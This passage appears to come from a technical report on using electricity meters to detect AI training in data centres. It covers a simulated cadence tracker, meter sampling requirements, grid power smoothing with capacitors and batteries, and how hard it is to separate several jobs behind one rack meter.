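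When a meter takes one reading a second, workload rhythms of 0.9 Hz and 1.1 Hz both appear as a false 0.1 Hz wave, which repeats every ten seconds. An analyst who looks for a rhythm near 1 Hz will find nothing there. The false wave might still attract attention, but cooling equipment or a job scheduler could also produce a ten-second cycle.

Many meters average over the whole interval between reports, so both effects apply. If such a meter reported once a second, it would record the 0.9 Hz rhythm as a wave that repeats every ten seconds, at 11% of its original height.

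### A simulated facility

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a meter with suitable settings could reveal training by an operator who doesn't try to hide it. They simulated a data centre's power draw in two situations, one in which a large training run dominates the facility and one in which language-model inference replaces that run. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs continue in the background in both, so the detector can't tell the situations apart just by detecting some training.

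The training runs follow Ko and Zhu's model, with cadences between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues added slow drift to the cadence of the main run, to imitate the effect of hardware faults. The inference model is their own. It has three parts:

- Token generation produces irregular fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz.
- Changes in the mix of requests make these fluctuations grow and shrink over several seconds.
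- Prompt processing adds short bursts of power at random times.

The basic simulated meter takes 20 readings a second without averaging and adds a little random noise. Each trace lasts five minutes. The detector, called a Viterbi tracker, comes from methods that researchers developed to follow submarines by sonar and to search for gravitational waves. It follows the cadence in five steps:

1. It cuts the trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, each starting 8 seconds after the last.
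2. For each frame, it calculates the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart.
3. It divides each strength by the median strength in that frame and takes the logarithm. The result, the contrast, is high only where a frequency stands out from its neighbours, so a general rise in power has no effect.
4. It looks for the path through the 36 frames with the highest total contrast. The path may change frequency, but it loses one point for every 0.0625 Hz that it moves.
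5. It divides the total by 36 and reports training if the score exceeds a threshold.

For example, a frequency that is 20 times stronger than the median has a contrast of about 3. If the cadence moves by one position between frames, the path loses one point and gains about three by following it, whereas it gains roughly nothing by staying put. The path therefore follows a strong rhythm as it drifts. Random noise also has peaks, but they jump between distant frequencies, so the path would lose more points than it gained by following them.

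There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The tracker doesn't have to try them all, because it processes the frames in order and stores only the best path to each of the 23 frequencies.

Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of the traces without the main training run would exceed it. They tested 200 traces of each kind at six levels of drift. The tracker detected every training run when the drift had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. Its detection rate stayed within four percentage points of the best any test could have reached on these simulated data.

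### Why a fixed-frequency test fails

A simpler test calculates one spectrum for the whole trace and checks whether any frequency stands out. It did almost as well as the tracker while the cadence stayed put, but not when the cadence drifted:

| Drift in cadence | Tracker | Fixed-frequency test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 Hz | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 0.4 Hz | 1.00 | 0.23 |

The fixed test averages the spectra of 51-second segments, which are long enough to separate frequencies only 0.02 Hz apart. This helps with a steady rhythm, because all its energy falls in one narrow peak. With a drift of 0.1 Hz, the cadence typically varies over a range about ten times as wide as that peak, and its energy spreads into a low, broad hump that is hard to distinguish from inference. The tracker's shorter frames measure frequency less precisely, but the cadence has less time to change within each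 one.

How much this matters depends on how steady real runs are. Kimpson and colleagues cite a report from the training of Llama 3, in which temperature changed throughput by 1 to 2% over a day. For a cadence of 1 Hz, that is a shift of 0.01 to 0.02 Hz, and the fixed test might still work. The hardware faults that slow a run by tens of percent would shift the cadence by several times 0.1 Hz, and the fixed test misses two runs in five at a shift of 0.1 Hz.

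### From five minutes to a whole day

A 1% false-alarm rate sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute traces, so a facility that only runs its permitted work would trigger about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a method that combines the traces. It compares each tracker score with 5,000 simulated scores from permitted work and calculates:

p = (1 + number of the 5,000 scores at least as high) ÷ 5,001

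evidence = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The method multiplies the evidence from successive traces and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. An ordinary trace of permitted work has a p of about 0.5 and contributes a factor of 0.7, so the product tends to shrink. A trace that scores above all 5,000 contributes a factor of 35. Two such traces in a row give 1,250, which triggers the alarm after ten minutes.

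In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the method raised three false alarms. The simulation assumes that the scores of permitted traces are independent of one another. A real facility may run the same unusual job for weeks, in which case its false alarms would cluster.

### The meter that the tracker needs

Kimpson and colleagues repeated the test with slower meters and longer averages:

| Readings per second | Averaging window | Runs detected |
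|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | None | Nearly all |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. If it fails either condition, the tracker misses about two thirds of the runs.

Both failures follow from the arithmetic above. A one-second average removes cadences near 1 Hz, in the middle of the range, but only weakens those at the edges. With one reading a second, a cadence of 0.9 Hz appears as a 0.1 Hz wave, which is outside the tracker's search range. Cadences below 0.7 Hz or above 1.3 Hz, which make up 40% of those simulated, appear as waves between 0.3 and 0.5 Hz. The tracker can still find these waves, which may explain why detection did not fall further.

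Two readings a second are enough only because the simulated meter allows aliasing. A cadence of 1.2 Hz then appears as 0.8 Hz, which is still within the search range, and the tracker works without the true frequency. Many digital instruments filter out rhythms too fast for their sampling rate. With a sharp filter of this kind, the meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

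The equipment between the GPUs and the meter can also suppress a narrow band of frequencies. Halving the swing in such a band had almost no effect on detection, but removing 90 to 100% of the swing around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz cut detection to between 45 and 63%.

A purpose-built meter can easily meet these requirements, but most existing logs fall far short. A rack meter that averages over each second and reports once a second fails both, as do logs with a reading every 30 seconds or five minutes. A verifier would need to install a faster meter or get a faster stream from the existing one.

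### What the simulation leaves open

All these rates come from simulated power. Nobody has yet tested the tracker on a real multi-GPU training run through an outside meter. Ko and Zhu compared their training model with public traces and engineers' experience, but could not check it quantitatively because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. Detailed published profiles don't provide these measurements either. Vercellino and colleagues, for example, used a model to scale their server measurements up to a whole facility.

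The inference model has weaker support than the training model. Kimpson and colleagues based it on how serving software schedules requests, chose the size of the fluctuations themselves and did not compare it with measured traces. They made the fluctuations large, as if a single copy of a model served all the requests. With many independent copies, the fluctuations would partly cancel out, so real inference may be easier to tell from training. But it may be harder if it is more regular than the model assumes, as it can be when a server works through a long queue of similar requests. The threshold would then be too low, and the false alarm rate for permitted work would exceed 1%.

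The main job also receives nine tenths of the facility's peak AI power. That share fits a building devoted to one training run, but not a cloud data centre with many customers. The tracker still detected every run when Kimpson and colleagues reduced the share to as little as a fifth, but the other jobs came from the same training and fine-tuning models, so it is unknown how well the tracker would work alongside a real mix of jobs.

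The simulation also assumes that the power supplies and wiring pass the rhythm on unchanged. NVIDIA's measurements on the GB200 rack support this for older power supplies, but not for the newer ones described below.

Finding a rhythm in a power trace is also not enough to determine how much computing took place, and power alone sets only a loose limit on that amount. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated that in the worst case a trace from A100 GPUs could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's entire declared capacity.

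### Power smoothing to protect the grid

The regular power swings of AI training also cause problems for electricity companies. Swings of tens of megawatts can strain equipment, and if they repeat at a natural frequency of a generator or a long transmission line, the oscillation can grow. Choukse and colleagues describe a typical requirement that would limit oscillations between 0.1 and 20 Hz, a band that includes the whole range the tracker searches.

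Such limits may become a condition of connecting to the grid. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites work towards connection rules that restrict how far a data centre's power may swing at different frequencies. An operator with nothing to hide may therefore have to weaken the signal that a verifier wants to measure. It could either make the GPUs draw steadier power or leave them unchanged and smooth the supply with stored energy.

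#### Making the GPUs steadier

The first approach raises power use during the low-power periods, either by running extra calculations or by enforcing a minimum power level in hardware. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* reports that engineers on large training runs added a software setting called "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup", which generates dummy work. At gigawatt scale, the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Choukse et al. and Oracle have each built more refined versions that stop the dummy work within milliseconds when the training job needs the GPU again.

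NVIDIA's GB200 has a built-in minimum power draw, which the operator can set as high as 90% of the GPU's rated power. Peaks can still reach 110%, so power can swing by up to 20% of the rated level, which would be about 20 megawatts for a 100-megawatt job. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a 90% minimum on a production trace, energy use rose by 10.5%.

This smoothing also wears out the hardware that provides it. Choukse and colleagues consider the hardware's expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years, whereas Oracle puts the life of NVIDIA's built-in features at one to two years, depending on use. Operators therefore have a reason to use these features only when necessary. The same training job could produce a strong rhythm one week and a weak one the next, so a verifier comparing new traces with old ones would need to know the smoothing settings.

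#### Storing energy

The second approach stores energy while the GPUs communicate and releases it while they compute. It wastes less electricity. To flatten the power completely, the store must supply the following amount in every step:

energy = swing × *d* × (1 − *d*) × step length

Here *d* is the share of the step the GPU spends computing. With a swing of 300 watts, a *d* of 0.7 and a cadence of 0.9 Hz, the result is 70 joules per GPU. A five-second step would require 315 joules.

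NVIDIA fitted the power supplies of its GB300 racks with capacitors that store 65 joules per GPU. By this estimate, the capacitors could nearly flatten the one-second rhythm but would remove only about a fifth of the five-second one. Newer GPUs draw more power than the H100, so their swings may exceed 300 watts. In NVIDIA's own measurements, the new supplies largely eliminated variations in the power drawn from the building and cut the peak by 30% while a language model was training.

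NVIDIA's next-generation Vera Rubin racks have about six times the energy storage of the GB300's generation. If the comparison applies to the same capacitors, that is roughly 390 joules per GPU, which would cover both examples above. Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) lists a buffer that stores more than 1,200 joules and keeps the shelf's input current smooth when the load changes.

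*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) points out that capacitors can charge and discharge very often without much wear, but hold too little energy to help for minutes. Batteries cover the slower changes. *EasyRider* combines capacitors and batteries in a rack power supply that spreads changes lasting milliseconds over 30 seconds or more. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar prototype that kept changes in supply power within a set limit during a real training job. The prototype can deliver up to 10 kilowatts, about the combined swing of 33 GPUs that each vary by 300 watts, and its parts cost $3,500.

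Storage can also serve a whole site. xAI uses Tesla's Megapack batteries at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, according to SemiAnalysis. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes controlling these batteries to smooth such a large load well as an open problem.

#### What remains for the meter

Moderate smoothing may not matter much to a verifier. Kimpson and colleagues' tracker lost little accuracy when they removed half the swing near the cadence. It looks for a frequency that stands out from its neighbours, so the absolute size of the swing matters less, as long as it stays above the meter's noise. A grid rule that allowed a 100-megawatt job to swing by 10 megawatts would still leave a large signal.

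If a rack's energy storage smooths power strongly, roughly like a 30-second average, the averaging formula leaves at most 1.2% of a 0.9 Hz swing. For 100,000 GPUs that each swing by 300 watts, the combined swing would shrink from 30 megawatts to about 0.35 megawatts or less. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this case, but they acknowledge that a large enough store would erase the rhythm from the meter's readings.

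They propose putting a meter between the storage and the GPUs, where the power still rises and falls. A meter on the storage itself would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the rises and falls it smooths out. Either meter would also help a verifier who suspected that an operator had installed the storage to conceal training.

Metering between the energy storage and the servers is fairly easy when the batteries serve a whole site, since each rack or row can have a meter on its own supply. It is harder with the new racks, where the capacitors sit inside the power supplies. Choukse and colleagues recommend putting storage in the rack because it protects everything upstream, including distribution units and backup power systems. But the storage then sits between the servers and any meter on the rack's input cable, so the verifier's meter has to go inside the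 rack, on the direct-current connection between the power supplies and the servers.

Moving the meter closer to the GPUs helps only when energy storage is smoothing the power draw. If the GPUs themselves draw steadier power, a slow meter next to them also records a smoothed signal. A fast probe might still distinguish filler work from training, but neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson recorded a GPU with grid smoothing switched on.

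### The cost of measuring closer to the chip

Measuring closer to the chips requires more sensors and often produces more data. A probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's, taking ten million two-byte samples a second, produces 20 megabytes a second. One on each of 100,000 GPUs would produce 2 terabytes a second in total, or about 173 petabytes a day. A single building meter that takes ten readings a second produces 20 bytes a second, or 1.7 megabytes a day.

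| Placement for 100,000 GPUs | Sensors | Samples per second, each | Total data rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every GPU, Gargiulo and Kulp's full rate | 100,000 | 10 million | 2 TB/s |
| Every GPU, Kimpson's rate | 100,000 | 200,000 | 40 GB/s |
| Every GPU, Gargiulo and Kulp's lowest rate | 100,000 | 38,000 | 7.6 GB/s |
| Every rack of 72 GPUs | 1,389 | 10 | 28 kB/s |
| Building input | 1 | 10 | 20 B/s |

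The table assumes two bytes per sample and one meter per rack or building. A large building usually has several electrical inputs, and a rack with several power shelves may need more than one meter, but the total amount of data would still be tiny.

A verifier would not have to transmit or store all the data from fast probes. A small processor beside each GPU could reduce every five-second window to the 30 features that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier uses. At four bytes per feature, that is 24 bytes a second per GPU, or 2.4 megabytes a second for all 100,000 GPUs. The data rate is then no longer the obstacle, and the main cost is installing and maintaining 100,000 probes and their processors.

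Metering racks on the GPU side of their energy storage takes about one seventieth as many sensors as probing each GPU. These meters could record the rhythm of a large run even where the racks smooth the power they draw. They can't replace the fast GPU probes for a job that fits on one GPU, because its rhythm is too weak for a rack meter to pick up.

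## Separating several jobs behind one meter

A rack meter records the combined power of all the jobs in the rack. If *n* jobs run on separate servers, the meter reads:

P(t) = p₁(t) + p₂(t) + … + pₙ(t) = Σ pᵢ(t)

Here pᵢ(t) is the power of job *i* at time *t*. Idle servers, switches and fans add further terms. An observer may want to know one term, such as the power a customer's job draws, or only the job's label, such as "training". Either way, each reading gives one equation with several unknowns. If two jobs together draw 40 kilowatts, one could be drawing 10 and the other 30, or both could be drawing 20. To tell which, the observer needs to know something about how each job's power changes over time.

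### From household appliances to programs

Engineers call the household version of this problem non-intrusive load monitoring. George Hart and colleagues at MIT developed it in the early 1980s to identify which appliances a home was using from a single electricity meter. A simple method is to look for sudden changes in total power. If power rises by 150 watts, then by 2,000, and falls by 2,000 three minutes later, a refrigerator has probably started and a kettle has boiled. The method assumes that only a few appliances usually change state within a short interval, which Hart called the switch continuity principle.

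Copos and Peisert (*Catch Me If You Can*, 2020) adapted the idea to a rack of computers. They note that an appliance has few states and usually stays in each for a while, whereas a program's power draw can change very quickly. If ten training jobs each completed one cycle of computing and communicating every second, they would produce about twenty large power steps a second, too many to match one by one using a meter that takes ten readings a second. Homes also contain a fairly standard set of appliances, as Guan and colleagues note, while a server can run any number of programs of any kind.

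Guan and colleagues nevertheless expect server jobs to be easier to separate than appliances. Many jobs repeat on a fixed schedule, while most appliances are heaters or motors with similar power patterns. In a sample of 10,000 jobs from Microsoft's Azure cloud, 91% had some repeating pattern, and for about three quarters the standard deviation of power was less than 60% of the average. But these figures come from five-minute averages, which preserve daily and hourly cycles and remove the fast changes that worry Copos and Peisert, so a job that looks regular can still change unpredictably from second to second.

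### One job's share of a rack

The size of a job relative to its rack limits how visible it can be. Suppose that a rack holds 36 equal servers, each drawing 350 watts on average, for a total of 12.6 kilowatts. A job runs on four of them, and its power swings by 20%, or 70 watts per server. The rack's total then moves by 280 watts:

4 ÷ 36 × 20% = 2.2%

Whether anyone can detect a 2.2% change depends on the other 32 servers. If each server's power fluctuates independently by 5% (17.5 watts), the fluctuations partly cancel and add up to about 99 watts. The job's swing is nearly three times as large. If the 32 servers all work on one synchronised job, their fluctuations add up in full to 560 watts, twice the smaller job's swing. An observer could then find the smaller job only if its power draw had a distinctive shape or rhythm.

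### Ten programs on a production rack

Copos and Peisert ran their experiment between 2015 and 2017. They wanted to help supercomputer administrators notice misuse. In 2014, for example, researchers had used a machine owned by the US National Science Foundation to mine cryptocurrency. Job scheduler logs are often little help, because they may record only an uninformative program name.

The rack belonged to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and held 36 servers with ordinary processors. One sensor on the supply to the rack's distribution unit sampled the current about 30,000 times a second and recorded 120 averaged values a second. The researchers chose twelve benchmarks that imitate scientific calculations and ran each 50 times, alone on the rack and always with the same input. Two benchmarks were too short to analyse. The researchers cut the recordings of the other ten into two-second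 windows, calculated features for four consecutive windows at a time, and trained a random forest to identify the program.

With one program running, the results varied widely:

| Program | Precision | Recall | F score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMG, GTC and MiniFE (each) | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| BT | 94% | 97% | 0.95 |
| LU | 89% | 100% | 0.94 |
| SP | 94% | 84% | 0.89 |
| MG | 100% | 54.5% | 0.70 |
| EP | 51% | 76% | 0.50 |
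| IS | 17% | 100% | 0.28 |
| CG | 50% | 3% | 0.06 |

Six of the ten programs had F scores above 0.85. The three with perfect scores used more of the rack's resources and drew much more current than the rest. The classifier missed 97% of the CG examples, often confusing CG with EP, whose current is nearly constant and so has few features to recognise. It also labelled parts of most other programs as IS, so IS had a precision of only 17% despite perfect recall.

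The researchers then added up to ten other programs to the target's recording. Average accuracy fell with each addition but stayed better than random guessing. To estimate how much of the loss was unavoidable, they calculated the mutual information between the original recording and the mixture, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. They treated this as a ceiling on accuracy. The ceiling also fell as they added programs, and the classifier stayed within 15 to 20% of it. It is only a rough guide, because mutual information does not directly measure how often a classifier can identify the target correctly. Still, it suggests that much of the loss came from the mixing itself, which a better classifier could not undo.

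Copos and Peisert's abstract reports precision of up to 97% and recall of 95% "even in noisy scenarios", but these figures are for programs that stood out, not averages. MiniFE, one of the heavy programs, still had precision and recall of about 93% among ten others. SP, which scored 0.89 alone, became much harder to identify. Precision generally fell more than recall, so the typical error was to report a program that was not running. An administrator could check a few such reports by hand, but each one might lead a verifier to make a false accusation.

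The test was also favourable because the classifier had been trained on other runs of the same programs, with the same inputs, on the same rack. Copos and Peisert argue that this matters less at a supercomputing centre, where 10 to 50 applications typically account for 60 to 80% of the work. They had not yet tested how new inputs, software versions or compiler settings would affect the result.

### Mixtures made by addition

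Copos and Peisert made each mixture by adding recordings of programs run separately, with the additional recordings starting at random points. This gave them many more combinations than they could have run on a busy production rack. The scheduler assigns each server to one application at a time, so the applications' power should add up, unlike that of jobs sharing one GPU. The laboratory's staff also considered the mixtures realistic.

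The random starting points made some mixtures easier than others. If a second program began near the end of the target's recording, most of the target remained unmixed. Recall for MG was higher with three additional programs than with two, which the researchers attribute to this randomness.

Each recording also covers a whole rack. The lighter benchmarks drew about 27 amps on average, so eleven such recordings add up to nearly 300 amps. On the real rack, eleven programs would have had to divide the 36 servers, about three each. A program on three servers may draw power in a different pattern from the recording, because it splits its calculations differently and spends a different share of its time communicating.

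Jobs on separate servers can still affect each other through the network. In *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) ran several imitation training jobs at once on systems that included large supercomputers and a GB300 NVL72 rack. The jobs exchanged real data, but timed pauses replaced the calculations. They concluded that measurements of a job running alone can be misleading, because other jobs and the placement of servers can greatly change its performance. They did not measure power, but a neighbour's traffic could slow a training job's iterations, so a power recording of the job running alone would show a faster rhythm than the job has on a shared network.

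The scheduler can create another connection between jobs. Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026), in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, simulated a data centre in which inference gets GPUs first and queued training jobs use whatever is left. The simulation used power profiles from 98,000 jobs at MIT and data on 44 million language-model requests to Azure. When inference demand fell, queued training jobs started on the freed GPUs, so total power often varied less with a mixture of inference and training than with either alone.

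Adding up recordings of jobs run alone would miss this effect. If the power of two unrelated jobs varies by 10 kilowatts each, their total varies by about 14 kilowatts, but it varies less if the jobs fill each other's gaps. The equation at the start of the section still holds, but pᵢ(t) is no longer the power that job *i* would have drawn alone. In Majumder and colleagues' simulation, this effect occurs over minutes and hours, so it should matter more for slow power logs than for a one-second training rhythm.

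### Estimating the power of known jobs

Guan and colleagues' WattScope system instead estimates how much of a server's power each job uses, relying on the cluster's scheduler to report which jobs are running there. With these estimates, a cloud customer could learn the energy use of each application without installing monitoring software.

The system has a library of neural networks, each trained for a particular job or type of job, and uses the scheduler's information to choose among them. The chosen network estimates the job's current power from the last 100 readings of the server's total power, which cover a little over eight hours at five-minute intervals. About six days of training data are enough, and more data help only slightly.

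To measure the error, Guan and colleagues averaged the difference between estimated and true power, then divided it by the job's average power:

| Test | Source of the power data | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Five jobs on one server | Azure usage logs | 22.4% |
| One job on each of 1,100 servers, with about 40 others | Google usage logs | 9.2% |
| Jobs replayed on real servers for three weeks | Outside power meters | 7.1% |

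In the test with 1,100 servers, the error was 10% or less for 69% of the jobs and above 20% for about 8%. These errors should be compared with those of a simpler method, because a job with steady power is easy to estimate. If a job's power follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of its average, always guessing the average gives an error of about 8%. Guan and colleagues report results for this simple method only in the five-job test, where its error was 32.5%. WattScope's error there was about a third lower, but it is unclear how much WattScope improved on the simple method in the larger test.

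The first two tests also used constructed power data. Guan and colleagues knew of no public dataset with the measured power of individual applications, so they started from logs of processor and memory use. They measured how one physical server's power changed with its workload and used those measurements to convert the logs into watts. They then added the jobs' power together, so the total exactly equals the sum of its parts, with no error from the conversion or from jobs affecting each other.

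The replay is a better test because it used real meters. But instead of the original applications, the servers ran a stress-testing tool that reproduced the recorded levels of use, and the researchers measured each job's true power by running it alone. All three tests divided the power of single servers among their jobs. Guan and colleagues say WattScope can also divide a rack's power among its servers, but they concentrated on jobs within a server.

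Converting usage logs into watts is likely to be less accurate for GPUs. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) reconstructs an AI cluster's power from such logs and warns that its basic curve for training can exceed measured average power by 15 to 45%. Inference needs a separate correction because a GPU generating tokens draws substantial power even when the reported use of its multiprocessors is low. A version of WattScope trained on reconstructed GPU power could therefore match the reconstruction accurately and still misestimate the actual power.

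### Why known jobs are easier

An estimator like WattScope already knows which jobs are present and roughly how much power each one uses, so even a crude estimate should be close for a steady job. An observer trying to identify unknown jobs also has to find out how many there are. If five programs from a library of fifty are running, there are about 2.1 million possible combinations, before counting different inputs, starting times and numbers of servers. There may also be programs running that are outside the library, which the observer has no recordings of.

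An estimate that is 10% too high may be good enough for an electricity bill, but a label is either right or wrong. Two programs with nearly the same power pattern can have entirely different purposes.

Dividing a machine's power between jobs is difficult even when the jobs are known. *Coca4ai* (2024) describes a research cluster with 32 GPUs in 12 machines, each machine with its own outside meter. The system gets each job's processes from the scheduler and divides a machine's power according to the processor time each job uses. Software readings, multiplied by a constant, matched the outside meters to within 16%, but that comparison checks the total for a machine, not the division between jobs. Processor time may also be a poor basis for the division when most of the power goes to the GPUs. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) adds that such methods need a measured reference for calibration, and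 that dividing power according to processor use becomes less accurate as workloads become more varied. Vamja and colleagues found the same problem inside a partitioned GPU.

In compute accounting, the operator's declaration would provide the list of jobs, and the verifier could compare the sum of their predicted power with the meter:

unexplained power = measured total − sum of predictions

This is easier than identifying every job from the total, but small errors still matter. An NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays, so each tray accounts for about 5.6% of the rack's computing power. A 5% prediction error would be nearly as large as the consumption of a whole tray, so the comparison could not reliably reveal a small undeclared job.

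### How many jobs run in an NVL72 rack

The problem would largely disappear if each AI rack ran only one job. Racks such as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 can run several, although they seem suited to single jobs because fast NVLink connections join all 72 GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, the rack forms a single NVLink partition by default. This lets all the GPUs communicate with each other, but the scheduler may still give them to different jobs. An administrator can also divide the rack for separate tenants, and NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* gives the example of two partitions with half the trays in each.

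Operators have good reasons to mix jobs. In a May 2026 post, NVIDIA recommends that large jobs use 16 of a rack's 18 trays, partly because many training jobs work best with a power-of-two number of GPUs. Small jobs can then use the other two trays. NVIDIA tested this policy in a simulated cluster of 20,000 GPUs running 15,000 jobs over seven days. The scheduler put small jobs mainly on the last two trays of each rack, and the cluster stayed within about 1% of the highest possible occupancy.

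CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, advises customers in its guide *Topology and block scheduling in Slurm* to use at most 16 trays per rack for one part of a job, so that the job can still run if a tray fails. One of the guide's examples places an eight-tray job and a four-tray job in the same rack. Customers can request sole use of a rack, but CoreWeave recommends this only when necessary, such as for benchmarking, because any trays the job doesn't use stay idle.

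NVL72 racks therefore can't be assumed to run one job each. None of these documents counts how many racks are mixed in practice, and the answer probably depends on the operator. Under NVIDIA's recommended policy, a common arrangement would be one large job with one or two small ones beside it. If every GPU's power swings by 300 watts, the jobs contribute the following amounts:

| Job | GPUs | Share of the rack's GPUs | Swing |
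|---|---|---|---|
| Large job on 16 trays | 64 | 89% | 19.2 kW |
| Small job on 2 trays | 8 | 11% | 2.4 kW |

The large job has about the same share as the dominant training run in Kimpson and colleagues' simulated facility. The small job is much harder to find because the large job's swing is eight times as big.

The mix of job sizes affects how serious this is. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that on a cluster for developing language models, small jobs were the most common but large jobs used most of the GPU time, and it cites the same pattern at other large AI clusters. If this pattern is typical, a rack meter would miss or confuse many jobs but might still account for most of the computing. That would suit a verifier looking for large training runs better than an administrator tracking every user's activity.

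### What carries over to AI racks

In Copos and Peisert's experiment, programs were easiest to find when they used a lot of power and had a distinctive pattern. Large synchronous training runs have both properties, but small inference jobs often have neither, so a classifier would probably confuse them more often. The experiment's accuracy figures do not carry over, because it used CPU-only servers from more than a decade ago. Its sensor also recorded 120 values a second, about twelve times as many as Kimpson and colleagues expect verifiers' meters to record.

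A training job's power draw repeats with each step, a regular rhythm that most household appliances lack. Adding two signals leaves their frequencies unchanged, so if one job completes 0.9 steps a second and another completes 1.2, the meter's trace contains both rhythms. A 16-second recording is long enough to distinguish them, even if the steps overlap constantly. But training power changes abruptly, so a job running at 0.6 steps a second also produces a weaker rhythm at 1.2 Hz, which an analyst could mistake for a second job. Two jobs with nearly equal step rates would also be hard to separate, especially if those rates drift.

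Kimpson and colleagues' tracker does not divide the total among jobs. They acknowledge that at a facility allowed to do some training, it would also detect the permitted runs. The verifier would need other information to find out which run produced a rhythm and how large that run was.

Meters on several racks could provide some of it. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a job on 512 GPUs uses 16 trays per rack, so it occupies eight racks, with small jobs running alongside it. All eight meters should record the large job's rhythm at the same time, while unrelated small jobs differ from rack to rack. If the verifier averages the eight traces, the common rhythm remains and independent fluctuations of equal size shrink by a factor of about 2.8. The meters would need synchronised clocks, and the small jobs would have to be independent from rack to rack, which would not hold if one of them were spread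 over several racks.

### The missing measurement

No published measurement from 2025 or 2026 appears to separate mixed GPU jobs behind a single meter. The closest case, *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, works in the opposite direction, using GPU telemetry and rack meters to build a model that predicts a rack's total power, including processors, networking and storage. A controller then used the model to adjust known jobs so that the cluster met a power target. The experiment shows that rack readings are useful for checking a total, but the researchers did not try to recover the individual jobs from it.

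Other recent work measures either individual jobs or their combined power use. Kimpson recorded training and inference together, but on one GPU. Vercellino and colleagues profiled AI jobs individually and used the results to plan whole facilities. *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (Islam and Ren, 2018), an older experiment on shared data centres, tracked other tenants' combined power use with a correlation above 0.90.

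A first test could use existing data. Wang and colleagues have released power traces from 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs, with ten readings a second for each GPU and a record of what each run was doing. Researchers could add these traces together in many combinations and measure how often a classifier finds the training jobs. The result would have the same weakness as Copos and Peisert's mixtures, since jobs recorded separately cannot delay each other or compete for GPUs. A stronger test would run the jobs together on one rack, record their total power draw with an outside meter and check the classifier's answers against each GPU's own telemetry.

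## Workload variety, drift and false alarms in production

In a laboratory, experimenters choose the programs and run nothing else on the machine, but the operator of a shared cluster doesn't know in advance what its users will run. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) presents logs of more than a million jobs from about six months on one cluster at MIT. The cluster has 224 servers with two GPUs each and 480 servers with none. Some jobs get a server to themselves, while others share one.

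Hardware problems also make production workloads more varied. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) examined a year of records from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The records covered more than 840,000 jobs and contained 250,000 log entries about GPU failures, or nearly 700 a day. Many of these entries may describe minor or repeated faults, but a serious fault can stop a job, which then has to restart and reload its data. Most laboratory traces contain no such interruptions.

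Power also depends on which applications are running. Zhao, Rrapaj and colleagues found a large gap between average and peak power at NERSC, a US computing centre for scientific research, and attributed it to the mix of applications. On an AI cluster, the number of user requests also changes through the day, GPUs sit idle between jobs, and engineers update the software. A classifier can therefore become less accurate over time even if nobody changes it, a problem called drift.

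### Classifiers built on cluster data

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used the MIT logs for a public competition to identify which of 26 neural networks a job was training. They supplied one-minute windows with 540 readings from each of seven GPU sensors, including power, temperature and memory use. The largest class contained about 7% of the labelled jobs, so always guessing that class would give about 7% accuracy.

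Tang and colleagues' best baseline method reduced each window to 28 numbers describing how much each sensor's readings varied and which sensors varied together. A random forest using these numbers was right 93.0% of the time on windows from the middle of a job. On the first minute of a job, none of their methods did better than 83.2%. They suggest that most jobs begin similarly, by loading and preparing data. Frequent restarts would give a production classifier more of these difficult windows.

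The scores may also be somewhat too high. About 18,000 GPU recordings came from only 3,430 jobs, because many jobs used several GPUs. Tang and colleagues used 80% of the recordings for training and 20% for testing, but they don't say whether they kept each job's recordings together. If they didn't, the classifier may have been trained on one GPU's recording and tested on a nearly identical one from the same job.

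The competition can't measure how often a classifier mistakes ordinary work for training, which a verifier would need to know. All the labelled jobs were training runs, which the team ran itself to label them. The other million or so jobs, which users submitted for their own purposes, have no such labels.

Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, did use ordinary users' jobs. They took more than 60,000 jobs that ran on Summit in 2021 and had no labels for them either, so they let the data suggest the classes:

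1. They averaged each server's power over ten seconds, then averaged across all the servers that a job used.
2. They calculated 186 features of the resulting curve, such as its swings, slopes and overall level, and used a neural network to compress them to ten.
3. A clustering program grouped jobs with similar features, and people checked that each group made sense before it became a class.
4. A classifier learned these classes and assigned each new job to one of them when the job finished.

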